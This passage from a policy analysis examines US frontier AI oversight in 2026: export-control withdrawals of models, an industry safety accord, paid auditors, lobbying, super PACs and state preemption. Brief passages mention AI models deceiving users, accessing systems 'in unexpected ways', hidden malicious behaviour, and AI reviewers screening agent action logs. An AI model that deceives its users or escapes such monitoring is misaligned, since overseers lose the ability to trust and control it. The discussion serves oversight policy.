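The order put the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency in charge of designing this system. They had to consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director, but the order doesn't mention the US center and provides no new money. The Treasury's role is awkward because it also collects federal taxes and manages the debt. If the government came to depend on AI companies for revenue, the officials most worried about losing it would already have a say in how the government reviews models. Nothing suggests that revenue motivated this arrangement in 2026.

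The order also ruled out mandatory licensing. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have required licenses anyway without a statute authorizing them, and the order cites none. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department invoked export controls to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both on June 12. A company that sells access online can't easily tell which of its users are foreign, so a ban on foreign users can take a product away from Americans too. The models returned on July 1.

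The US center had tested the technology only days before the withdrawal, and Fall was briefed on what it could do. But Transformer found that these evaluations had little influence on the outcome, which White House staff, cabinet members and business leaders fought over. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

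OpenAI soon faced similar pressure. On June 26 it confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to government-vetted organizations. According to RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default.

A few officials with legal authority can therefore halt a leading product within days, even without a licensing law, but they need technical staff to judge whether the danger is real and whether a fix has worked. The public cannot check what the government learned about Anthropic's models between June 12 and July 1, or what standard the models had to meet.

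Secrecy also makes the motive hard to judge. FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026) treats the two cases as proof that the voluntary program had become involuntary licensing. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* goes further and suggests that the administration was punishing Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models without restrictions. Punishment does not easily explain the restrictions on OpenAI, which had much better relations with the White House. Officials may also have had a sound security reason. Even a short published finding would have helped outsiders tell these explanations apart.

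By early August the administration had reportedly finished its framework for reviewing models, but it did not publish the framework. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it "voluntary" in name only. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists basic points that were still unclear in October, including which models the framework covers and whether developers may still share them with foreign governments. If they may not, the UK institute could lose early access to American models, however good its staff are.

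Unpublished rules also make it easier for officials to ask for something in return for approval. The administration had already tied Nvidia's chip licenses to a payment, and OpenAI's offer of a 5 percent stake became public while the government was still deciding on GPT-5.6. A developer can't prove it has met a standard it has never seen, so it has good reason to offer jobs, money or political support instead. Published criteria, a deadline for each decision and a right of appeal would make such bargains harder.

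### The September accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed to some in December. Those dates, shown in the table, come from *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

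| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

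According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways." But each company would write its own minimum standards, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who had not yet examined any models. In November the administration had still not explained how it would check that companies kept their promises.

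The accord may be a first step. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making it binding. Even in its present form, it could produce useful records, because an internal safety team and a board committee create documents that investigators can later demand. But it does little to build the government's own technical capacity, because the people who learn how the models behave will work for the companies or their auditors.

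### Auditors whom the companies pay

An auditor who depends on a developer for next year's contract has a reason to avoid unwelcome findings. Auditors of company accounts face the same conflict, but investors can sue over false statements and a public board inspects the auditors, two safeguards that the accord does not create.

The best evidence on this conflict comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes an experiment there. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories broke the limit for airborne particles, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59 percent did.

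For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the changes were made together, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the source of the payment and how much from the repeat measurements. Pollution is also much easier to remeasure than the chance that an AI model will deceive its users.

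The design could still work for AI. Developers would pay into a fund, and a public body would choose the auditors, pay them from the fund and repeat some of their tests. Random assignment would help less than it did in Gujarat, because few organizations can audit the most advanced models and they would keep auditing the same developers. Repeat tests would matter more, but the public body would need capable testers of its own to run them.

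### Company tools and computing credits

A testing body can also depend on a developer for access to the model it tests. Most advanced models are closed, so outsiders can use them only through the developer's systems. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) argues that states cannot properly monitor closed models, and cites OpenAI's refusal to disclose the size, training data or training method of GPT-4 as an example. A tester who sees only a model's answers can show that it can do something dangerous, but will find it harder to show that it can't.

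Thorough tests also cost a lot to run. If measuring how well a model can attack a power company takes 2,000 attempts at $500 each, the test costs $1 million. Eight such tests would use up most of the $11 million that NIST wants to add for rapid testing. A developer could help by providing free computing credits, but if it could also decide when the credits ran out, it would control how thoroughly the government looked for problems.

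A law could require each developer to provide a set amount of access at its own expense and let the agency decide how to use it. The agency would save money, and the developer could not cut a test short. Like token auditors, testers would need proof that they were testing the version customers would get.

Closer cooperation also has advantages, because people who work alongside a developer can learn things that no outside test would reveal. UK AISI has expanded its research agreement with Google DeepMind. But the institute would have more to lose by publishing a damaging result if the developer could end the agreement. Agreements with several developers reduce that risk, because the institute could keep working with the others if one withdrew.

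### Agencies that use the models they assess

The NSA decides which models count as covered frontier models, and it may also be a customer. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) cites an Axios report that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The June order encourages more such use by directing officials to help federal agencies, local governments, hospitals and banks get covered models for cyber defense where appropriate.

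An agency that uses a model every day learns its strengths and faults, which should make the agency better at judging it. But the agency also stands to lose if the model is restricted. If the NSA came to rely on a model to find weaknesses in military networks, for example, restricting that model might leave the networks less secure for months.

The dispute with Anthropic is evidence that such dependence doesn't always protect a company. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security even though the NSA was reportedly using its technology. In June, the Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models off the market. Dependence would probably matter more if the government had only one adequate supplier. Agencies can limit the problem by keeping a second supplier ready and having people who don't use the product assess it.

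### Using AI to test AI

AI could help a small testing body do the work of a much larger one. The US center's teams already combine automated tests with human ones. If a test produced 100,000 records of an AI agent's actions, a person reading 100 a day would need 1,000 working days, or about four years, to read them all. An AI reviewer might pick out 2,000 suspicious records, which the same person could read in 20 days.

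The person would also have to check a random sample of the records that the AI reviewer passed. If 1 percent of those records contained a serious problem, a sample of 500 would almost certainly include at least one of them, and reading all 500 would take only five more days. The sample could easily miss a much rarer problem. An agency that used AI this way would need fewer readers but more computing power, and it would still need experts who could recognize a problem.

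Whoever supplied the reviewing model would gain some control over the regulator. If the agency used a developer's model to examine that developer's products, the developer might see which tests the agency was preparing, and the reviewing model might have the same blind spots as the model under review. A rival developer's model would avoid some of these problems, but the rival would profit from a harsh report.

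Regulators outside the United States also have to worry about losing access to the models they use. A European agency whose tools ran on Fable 5 would have lost them overnight on June 12 because of a decision in Washington.

Open-weight models give an agency more independence because it can run them on its own machines and no company can change or withdraw them. They are usually somewhat weaker than the best closed models, and many of the strongest are Chinese. CAISSI's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* lists hidden malicious behavior in rival countries' systems among the dangers the center looks for. An agency could use several models from different suppliers and investigate where they disagreed. It would also have to keep control of its test questions, its records and a sample of human reviews.

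### How Congress would pay for a stronger regulator

The US center has no statute of its own, so a president can rename it, move its staff or stop its reports without asking Congress. Two House proposals from 2026 would change this. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write the center's existing work into law. The Great American AI Act, a draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, would also let the center license private organizations to audit models. Developers would have to use a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations.

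Both proposals would pay for the center with public money. Trahan and Obernolte's draft would authorize $100 million. Transformer reports that some lawmakers tried to raise the other bill's amount closer to that, but a House rule tied to a committee's spending ceiling limited it to $20 million. An authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate vote.

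Public funding would avoid fee negotiations like those between the Food and Drug Administration and drug companies, but the center would still depend on a yearly vote in Congress. The center currently has some support from both the administration and the AI industry. According to FedScoop, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Congress in January that the center could use more resources. OpenAI has also urged policymakers to give it more money.

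Licensed auditors would let the center cover more models than its own staff could test, but developers would presumably still choose and pay the auditors. The center could revoke licenses for careless work, though this threat would be credible only if the center repeated enough audits to catch mistakes. Repeating that many audits would probably take more than $20 million a year.

Transformer reports that some House members have considered placing the center in the Department of Energy, War or State instead of Commerce. The Commerce Department's main task is to promote economic growth, which can conflict with delaying a profitable model. The Department of War has military expertise, but it also wants to use the models. The Department of Energy has national security laboratories and powerful computers, but it also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. A separate agency, whose director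 the president could remove only for misconduct, would avoid more of these conflicts. However, it would be harder to create because the White House would have to give up some of the control it used in 2026.

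## AI companies' influence on the rules that govern them

AI companies already influence policy, although their corporate taxes make up very little of the government's revenue. They lobby officials, fund election advertising, hire former congressional staff and provide much of the technical information that lawmakers use. By Carpenter and Moss's test, this influence is regulatory capture only if the industry deliberately moved policy away from the public interest.

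### Counting capture in news articles

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, tried to catalog every way AI companies might capture their regulators. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to discuss news reports, and the team also read earlier work on industries such as tobacco, oil and pharmaceuticals. The team identified 27 mechanisms in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, influence over markets, evasion of the law, and influence over research and public debate.

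They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from a set the experts had collected. The other 75 were Reuters reports on AI regulation from the months around three international AI summits, between October 2023 and March 2025. Two people coded each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and chose none in common for 35. Each pair then discussed the differences and dropped any label they couldn't agree on.

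The final count was 249 instances, and only 11 articles contained none. But the list includes exaggerating what a technology can do, complaining in public about unfair rules, and breaking existing laws, all of which a company can do without changing any regulation. The results also depended heavily on the choice of articles, since lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the experts' own articles and 3 percent of the Reuters ones. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. The 249 instances therefore can't satisfy Carpenter and Moss's test, though the list could help an investigator decide where to look.

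One mechanism, "economic coercion of government," resembles revenue dependence. It covers companies that use an economic benefit or loss as a threat. One coder applied it to a report that the French AI developer Mistral had formed a partnership with a German defense company, apparently to build ties with the German government. The other coder disagreed, and the team limited the category to explicit threats. This makes coding more consistent, but it excludes cases where a finance minister fears losing a large taxpayer that has made no explicit threat.

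### What policy experts reported

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, conducted in early 2024. None of the experts worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. The table shows some of the channels of influence they considered important.

| Channel | Interviews | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Arguing that regulation would help China win an AI race |
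| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Influence over academics | 10 | Funding university laboratories |
| Managing information | 9 | Withholding details of how a model was trained |
| Status | 7 | Officials who want to be close to a famous executive |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | A venture capital firm's promise to fund candidates who share its views |

Most interviewees did not think the industry had captured American policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about its influence. They mainly feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, the kind of capture Stigler described.

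The interviews also show why Carpenter and Moss's first step, defining the public interest, is difficult for AI. The experts named 14 goals for regulation, including innovation, privacy and fairness, so a law that fails one expert's standard may satisfy another's. But preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. An investigator could start from that goal and ask, for example, whether companies had removed a safety requirement that would have prevented serious harm. California's SB 53, which legislators weakened after the industry lobbied, is a better candidate for this test than anything in the count of news articles. The investigator would still have to show that the discarded provisions would have made people safer.

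### Information and staff

Companies know more about their models than officials do, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists this advantage among the reasons AI regulation is especially prone to capture. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups did, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. If companies were burying regulators in technical material that only the companies could interpret, as some fear, the opposite pattern would be expected.

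Given this finding, developers are unlikely to capture regulators through public comments alone. But private briefings differ from comments in that the public can't read or answer them. A developer can also influence an official by leaving out information, such as a test result, and counting citations won't detect the omission.

Companies also fund outside experts, which may influence the questions those experts study even if they stay honest. *Infrastructural Capture* (Späth and Molinero Junior, 2025) cites a 2021 study of computer science faculty at four North American universities, in which most of those who disclosed their funding had received money from large technology companies. The paper argues that government reliance on the companies' computing systems adds to this influence. In its account, each contract makes the state more dependent, and that dependence helps the company win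 the next contract. This cycle is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how often it has changed a safety rule.

People also carry information when they change jobs. Wei and colleagues report that a top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer left for a policy job at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. In France, Cédric O, a former minister for digital affairs, co-founded Mistral and lobbied for an exemption from the European Union's AI Act that would have helped the company. The experts disagreed about how much such moves mattered in the United States, though some expected more of them once there were rules to interpret.

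A government that lacks technical staff may have to accept some of this risk. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that more technical expertise in congressional offices, some of it funded by companies, sometimes makes the most extreme regulation less likely. The industry may have softened the rules, or people who understand the technology may have removed unworkable ones. Industry experience also doesn't always bring influence. Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, headed the US testing center for only four days.

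### Lobbying and election spending

The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 percent in 2023, and industry hired 85 percent of them, according to a count cited by Wei and colleagues. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023.

AI groups spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money as long as it doesn't coordinate with a candidate. Most of the AI money came from two networks, Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one set of national rules in place of state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's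 president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which Anthropic has helped fund, wants stronger safeguards.

The spending had little visible success in close races. Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline." *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) finds that most of the AI and cryptocurrency industries' combined spending on competitive races went to losing candidates. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

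A high overall success rate means little, because a group that backs 18 safe candidates and two who lose close races can advertise a 90 percent success rate. By late October, only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to figures from The Intercept summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A donor may still back a safe candidate to gain the gratitude of someone who will soon vote on AI laws, and election results can't show whether it did.

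The Intercept reported that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group says this broke disclosure rules. If outsiders can't see who received the money, they will have trouble proving what it bought.

### The primary in New York's 12th District

The most expensive fight was over a Democratic nomination in Manhattan, where Leading the Future tried to defeat Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act. The act imposes safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) describes an early advertisement that attacked such laws as a "chaotic patchwork." Groups that Anthropic had helped fund then defended Bores.

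AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* cites The Verge's total of $27.4 million in spending, with $19.3 million for Bores and $8.2 million against him. Stan puts Public First's share at about $15 million. The $19.3 million may include money from other supporters, such as Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor who pledged $3.5 million, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). By either figure, the side that wanted more regulation spent far more.

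Bores, the candidate backed by Public First's side, lost on June 23 with 35 percent of the vote to Micah Lasher's 39. Leading the Future had kept Bores out of Congress, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. In a victory speech quoted by Fortune (2026), Lasher told the two companies, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you."

Nobody can tell from the result whether the advertisements caused Bores's four-point loss. They may have hurt him with some voters and made him better known to others. For Carpenter and Moss's test, it matters more that the race did not visibly weaken any AI rule. Leading the Future clearly intended to influence regulation and acted on that intention, but the nomination went to another candidate who favored AI safety.

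The spending could still deter lawmakers elsewhere from regulating AI. Bores warned that it would, and Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes punishing lawmakers who regulate it as one of the industry groups' aims. A legislator in a small state who saw $8 million spent against Bores might decide not to introduce a bill. Such deterrence would be hard to detect because there would be no vote or veto to examine.

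### The effort to override state AI laws

Congress can pass laws that override state rules, a power called preemption. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban in July by a vote of 99 to 1. Supporters then failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defense bill.

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It told the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous and to withhold some federal broadband money from the states that had them. It also asked officials to draft a preemption law for Congress, with exceptions for areas such as child safety. A president can't cancel a state law by order. State laws remain in force unless Congress overrides them, a court blocks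 them or the state changes them, so the order is not the ban on state AI regulation that Birhane and colleagues describe.

The order gave states that needed the broadband money a financial reason to drop their AI laws. But New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act later that month, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. California added more AI rules in September 2026. At the November elections, Leading the Future was still campaigning for a national law to override state laws.

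Companies reasonably argue for national rules because a developer that had to write 50 different safety reports would spend money on paperwork that it could have spent on testing. The argument is less persuasive for laws on catastrophic risk, because New York's and California's are similar and a developer could meet most of both with one safety program. Leading the Future says it supports regulation as long as Congress takes the lead. The public might lose nothing if Congress replaced the state laws with an equally strict national one. But if Congress removed them without replacing them, the case that companies had captured the rulemaking process would be much stronger, because their intention is already on record.

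### If AI companies paid much more tax

The table lists the routes of influence and how each might change if AI companies supplied a large share of government revenue. The last column is a judgment, since no country has yet been in that position.

| Route | Evidence so far | Effect of much larger tax payments |
|---|---|---|
| Money in politics | Heavy spending, few clear successes | Small, because donations depend on wealth rather than tax |
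| Control of information | Officials rely on developers for technical facts | Moderate, because budget forecasters would need the companies' figures too |
| Movement of staff | Prominent cases, disputed importance | Small, though companies might hire more tax officials |
| Fear of losing investment | A common argument, with little proof that it changed a rule | Large |
| Fear of losing a race with China | A common argument in Washington | Small |

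AI companies' political spending and tax payments would probably rise together, because both increase with profits. If a government became more lenient at the same time, observers might attribute the change to its need for tax revenue when political spending was the cause, or the reverse.

Fear of losing investment would grow most, because a safety rule would cost the government more revenue. If a rule reduced AI companies' taxable profits by 5 percent and their tax fell in proportion, the government would lose about $900 million a year from Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, which paid about $18 billion in federal corporate tax for 2025. If AI companies instead paid $540 billion, a tenth of federal receipts, the same rule would cost $27 billion a year. Opponents could cite that figure, while supporters would struggle to estimate the cost of an accident that might never happen.

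A company could use this fear to capture its regulators by threatening to leave. Singh and Reuel suggest that Singapore, where technology supplied 17.7 percent of GDP in 2024, could be vulnerable to such threats. They also list ways a government can push back, including by using its control over electricity, chips and public computing. The United States has more of this control than Singapore, and its customers are worth more to the companies. A threat to abandon the American market would therefore be hard to believe, though a company could still threaten to build its next data center abroad.

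Large AI taxpayers might also become easy political targets. On the day Graham lost, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, Stan reports. But people who resent a data center may want lower electricity bills or a share of the profits, and have no view on how AI models should be tested. A politician could satisfy them with a new tax, which would make the government more dependent on the companies.

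Other industries would also resist AI companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists lawyers, health care, education and finance among the groups whose interests AI may threaten, and they could press a regulator for rules that protect their jobs. Taxes on their wages also supply much of the government's revenue today. If AI replaced workers in these groups, the groups would lose some of their economic importance as AI companies gained it.

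Disagreement among AI companies may be a better protection against their influence. When one developer calls a rule ruinous and a rival supports it, officials have a reason to doubt the first company's claim. They should also question the rival's motives, because the rule may hurt its competitors more. But if a proposal, such as a long pause on new models, threatened all the companies, they might stop disagreeing, and a finance minister would then hear the same warning from every large AI taxpayer.
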